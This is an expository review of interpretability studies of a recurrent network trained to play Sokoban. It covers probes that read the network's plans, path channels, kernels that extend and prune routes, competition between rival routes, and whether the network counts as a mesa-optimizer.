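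### The game and the network

Each Sokoban level in these studies has four boxes to push onto four targets in a walled, eight-by-eight playing area. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several kinds of network on Sokoban. The best was a recurrent network called DRC(3,3), where DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the board-shaped map formed by one of these numbers across all the squares. Each layer updates every square by applying the same small blocks of trained weights, called kernels, to the three-by-three patch around it. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called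 a tick. Its activity carries over to the next move. After the third tick, a small final network produces the action logits and one state value.

Guez and colleagues designed the network without a list of plans, a simulator of the game or a maximum over actions, to see whether ordinary components could learn to plan without them. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of the test levels. A value iteration network adapted to Sokoban solved 56 per cent, and ATreeC, which has a built-in search tree, solved 57 per cent. The DRC also solved more levels when it had extra ticks before its first move. Guez and colleagues judged planning by such behaviour and deliberately did not examine the network's inner workings.

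In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their own copy and found that it had learned to give itself extra computation. According to *Pacing outside the box*, a summary of the study, the network often walks in circles before it tries to solve a level. When the researchers gave it time to think at the start, 75 per cent of the circles in the first five steps disappeared. This behaviour alone could not show whether the network used the extra computation to search or, as a commenter suggested it might, only to extract more features from the position, as a deeper network would.

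### Reading plans from the hidden layers

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) and looked for plans in its activity. For each square, they used linear probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. In the middle layer, the probes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Probes that read the input for the square and its eight neighbours scored only about 0.4. Early in training, the probes became more accurate as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

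The predictions, drawn as arrows on their squares, mostly form routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes a short route turns out to be blocked, and a longer one replaces it. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plan became a better predictor of what the agent later did.

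To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they sent the agent itself along a longer route, as described earlier, and also tried to make it push a box to its target by a long route when a short one was available. For the box test, they added the probe's direction for "no box will leave this square" along the short route, and its direction for the appropriate push at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route 56 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. With random edits of similar size, it did so 4 to 32 per cent of the time.

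AI systems have since repeated part of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed internal plans, without showing them the original paper. The teams recovered an average of 8.3 of the original paper's 11 findings, mainly those about probes, but did not discover that plans grow from both ends. Stephen Chung is a co-author of both papers.

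An agent could form and repair plans without comparing rival ones. To find out whether rival plans compete, researchers had to work out which weights build the plans.

### Path channels

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), later published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues did this for the FAR.AI copy, which has about 1.3 million parameters. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that they could interpret many of them without a probe. In a box-right channel, for example, high activity on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. Other channels do the same for the agent's own movements, and some combine several directions.

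They call these 59 channels path channels. Some are short-term and predict roughly the next 10 steps, while others are long-term and predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and the activity then moves into the short-term channel.

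The other 37 channels include maps of the targets and boxes, 21 channels that the researchers could not label, and two groups that carry the next move. A grid-next-action channel marks the agent's square with the direction the agent is about to move. A pooled-next-action channel spreads that signal over the whole board, where the final layers read it.

To find out which channels hold the plan over time, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of groups of channels by replacing their activity with what the network would have computed if it had seen only the previous position. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap, because doing the same to a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

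They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action of their choosing, and tried this on 10,000 moves:

| What the researchers edited | Edits that produced the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
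| Directions from a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Directions from a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels scored low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one. The probes from the 2024 study did worse than the channels in both cases. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also puts weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of each edit goes to those channels.

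### How routes grow and how walls prune them

The network's first layers place short pieces of route next to the agent, the boxes and the targets. The kernels between path channels then extend these pieces. If box-right is active on one square, a forward kernel activates box-right on the next square to the right, where the box would end up. A backward kernel extends the route back from the target to the squares from which a box could arrive. Other kernels add turns. The kernels therefore encode where each push leads, which is part of the rules of the game.

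A route stops extending when it reaches a target or an obstacle. Walls also produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the route. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a large level where a route growing backward from a target reached a junction. It went straight on instead of turning because the kernels for straight extension have larger weights, and further along it ran into a wall. Negative activity travelled back to the junction and weakened the choice to go straight, and the route grew along the other branch until it met the route from the box. When the researchers forced the activity near the wall to be positive, the network settled on a plan that ran through the wall.

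They also tested this on 512 levels. They looked for moments when a planned square lost more than half of its activity just after a neighbouring square had turned negative, and made the neighbour positive instead. This prevented the loss 85.1 per cent of the time in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent of the time in short-term ones. The short-term figure is lower partly because one direction can also suppress another in those channels, which is a separate source of negative activity.

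### A level with two equally good routes

Pruning can only remove routes that fail, so the network chooses between two working routes through a winner-take-all mechanism among its short-term path channels. On each square, activity in one direction's channels strengthens itself and reduces activity in the channels for the other directions. A sigmoid, a fixed function that squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1, then sharpens the difference.

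Taufeeque and colleagues built a level to demonstrate this. The target is below and to the right of a box, and the agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. The two routes are equally long.

1. By the second tick before the first move, both routes are visible in the path channels. On the box's own square, the box-down and box-right channels have similar activity.
2. Over the following ticks, the kernels extend both routes from the box and from the target.
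3. Down is slightly stronger on the box's square. Its lead grows, and by the last tick before the second move it has suppressed right.
4. The extension kernels carry the result along the routes, so that down-then-right becomes stable and right-then-down fades.

The researchers then set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the level again, and both routes stayed active. The right route had therefore lost because the down route suppressed it, not because its own support had run out. An internal comparison should produce this result in the cutting test. The update equations of the DRC's layers also contain no normalisation step, so a shared divisor can't explain why one route fell as the other rose.

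The suppressing weights developed during training. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves, which they call self, and to the channels of other directions, which they call cross. They combined the two in a score:

(self − cross) ÷ (|self| + |cross|)

The score is +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small the weights are. For the first 10 million steps, both weights were close to zero and the score was about −1, so different directions excited each other only slightly, if at all. By 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, the score had reached +1. The self weight then rose to about 0.5 and the cross weight fell to about −0.2.

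The researchers also trained four more networks from different random starting points. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 found by hand in the original, and every network had both short-term and long-term channels. All four had kernels that extend routes in both directions. The paper says in one place that all the networks have the suppressing weights and in another that most do. The replication covers the pattern of the weights but not the experiment of cutting them, which was done on the original network.

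### Where the value head fits in

As in a PPO agent, the value head is used only during training. The trained agent would make the same moves without it, so the value head does not help choose between the two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes the value by counting active squares in the path channels. That would make sense, because each remaining step lowers the total reward by 0.1. If the agent has placed no boxes, it can still earn 4 points for placing them and 10 for finishing the level. Without discounting, a plan with 40 steps left is worth 14 − 4 = 10 and one with 50 steps left is worth 9, so counting the planned steps is enough to tell them apart.

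In the two-route level, the correct value is the same whether the box goes down first or right first, and it would be the same if a wall blocked one of the routes, leaving nothing to compare. Someone who saw only the value output could not tell which route the network had chosen, or that there had been two. If the value head does count squares, its output may depend indirectly on the competition. While both routes are active, the count would include squares that the box will never cross, so the value would be too low until one route had suppressed the other. Nobody appears to have checked this, and even a brief dip would be hard to interpret without knowing about the path channels.

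### Whether the circuit meets the five conditions

The network represents two options at once, since down and right are both active on the box's square during the same ticks. Trained weights compare them by subtracting each from the other. This pattern was absent or reversed early in training, so the design did not force the comparison. The gates and sigmoids are fixed, but they would work just as well in a network whose directions did not affect each other.

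The result of the comparison must also determine the network's choice. The winning box route passes into the agent-movement channels, which find a path for the agent to the correct side of the box. Their output then passes into the next-action channels and the final layers. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's move in 86.3 per cent of cases. The cutting experiment showed two routes surviving in the hidden layers, but it did not measure how the agent's moves changed. The case that the network meets this condition therefore depends on combining the two experiments, which fit together well.

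The remaining requirement is that each option have a quantity that tracks how good it is, on a common scale. The activities share a scale in the sense that the network directly subtracts one from another. It is harder to say whether they track how good the routes are.

### Whether path activity is a value

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path activity resembles an action value. Each activity belongs to one direction on one square, as Q(s,a) belongs to an action in a state. Targets produce positive activity and obstacles negative activity, and both spread along the route much as reward information spreads between states in value iteration. The network then keeps the direction with the higher activity.

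They also point out that path activity differs from a true action value, which would be lower for a longer route because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The network usually picks the shorter route because kernels extend routes only a few squares per tick, so the shorter one tends to connect box and target first. Its activity then strengthens and suppresses the other route.

To test this, the researchers built a level with a left route of 13 squares and a right route of 7. They gave the longer route a head start by setting the network's starting activity by hand so that each route was two squares short of the target. Both routes then connected, but the left one arrived with higher activity, helped by the strong kernels for straight lines, and won. When the left route started three squares short and the right one two, the right route won. The extra pushes on the longer route reduce the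 reward by about 0.6, so the network rejected the better option in the first case. The starting activity was artificial, and the network might never reach such a state in normal play, but the experiment separates route length from time of arrival, which ordinary levels can't do.

One could therefore describe the process as a race between two routes. They grow at about the same speed, the first to connect wins, and the network doesn't need to record how much reward either would bring. The maze method described earlier, which counts ticks outward from a goal, also turns distance into time.

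The race account seems right about what the activity means, but the network still compares the routes. Each route's activity lowers the other's through trained weights, and when those weights are cut, both routes stay active. In a plain race, the routes would finish at different times without affecting each other, and a separate mechanism would have to select one. The network compares something like how well supported each route is so far, which in ordinary levels is a fair guide to which route is better. A blocked route's activity becomes negative, and a longer route's activity usually lags behind a shorter one's.

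It is only a rough guide, though. The mechanism reinforces the down direction more strongly than the right, which is how it breaks the tie in the two-route level. This bias is harmless when routes are equal, but it could let a slightly weaker route win. If the earlier two-unit circuit multiplied one unit's own activity by 1.1 at each update, that unit would win from a start of 0.50 against 0.52. Straight routes also have an advantage over routes with turns. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan wins for no good reason.

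They also found that on boards much larger than those in training, path activity fades as a route gets longer, and the network fails because its plans die out after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden activity by 1.2 let it solve some of these levels. So path activity can depend on length, at least on large boards, even if the head-start experiment shows that this effect alone doesn't determine which route wins.

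On balance, the circuit meets a weak form of the condition. It compares scores that are usually higher for better routes but are not estimates of reward.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say their work shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. FAR.AI had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing outside the box*, based on its behaviour. The circuit supports the claim much better because it shows that training produced a process that generates several candidate routes, discards those that hit walls and selects among the rest. This covers most of what Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer.

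The difficulty is their requirement that the system explicitly represent its objective. The closest this network comes is positive activity at targets and negative activity at obstacles, which amount to a preference for routes that get a box to a target. The preference for short routes has no such representation and comes from how fast routes grow. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues list "sort of a value function" among their findings, which is a fairer description than simply "a value function". They still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

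*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR.AI project, describes a network that marks the start and goal of a maze as positive and dead ends as negative, then spreads both until only the correct path remains. The post calls the network technically a learned optimizer but says it can pursue only a very limited range of goals, so the label can imply little. Its mazes have exactly one path between any two points, so the network finds the path by elimination and never has to choose between two that work. The Sokoban network does have to choose, so it is the better example of a learned comparison. Its goals are nearly as narrow, however, since it can only optimise how boxes and the agent move around a grid.

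It is reasonable to call the network a mesa-optimizer if an objective can be partly explicit and partly built into how the search unfolds, but the network does not meet a strict reading of the definition. The evidence that the network's routes suppress each other is the same under either reading.

### How much the design contributes

The DRC has no planning module, but its design suits Sokoban. Each hidden layer is a map of the board, so the network has a place to represent every square without having to learn one. Kernels that reach only to neighbouring squares match a game in which each push moves a box by one square. Repeated ticks give the network time to extend routes. Guez and colleagues call these biases weak but common. That is fair for convolution and recurrence in general, but in a grid game they provide much of the structure for a search that spreads from square to square.

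The DRC's design doesn't assign channels to directions or make directions suppress each other, and early in training they did not. Designs with more planning built in did worse than the DRC on Sokoban. On simple navigation mazes, which fit its assumptions, the value iteration network learned much faster than the DRC. After a million steps it solved 80 per cent of mazes, while the DRC solved 30 per cent. After 10 million steps the DRC was slightly ahead, with 99 per cent against 97.

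Strong play doesn't require recurrence either. In the experiments of Guez and colleagues, a large residual network, a feedforward design with many layers, solved 96 per cent of the Sokoban levels. Bush and colleagues probed their own smaller residual network, which had 24 blocks of layers, and found similar plans in it. The probes for box movements improved up to about the tenth block and those for agent movements up to about the sixteenth, so depth may serve the same purpose as ticks. Edits could steer this agent too, but only when the researchers made them four times as large. In Mini PacMan, another grid game, a DRC showed little sign of the long-range movement plans found in Sokoban, although probes could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps.

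These results suggest that networks with different architectures can represent plans, at least in grid games. The evidence that plans suppress each other is narrower because it comes from five networks that share the DRC(3,3) design and learned the same game. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer or residual network might learn a different algorithm.
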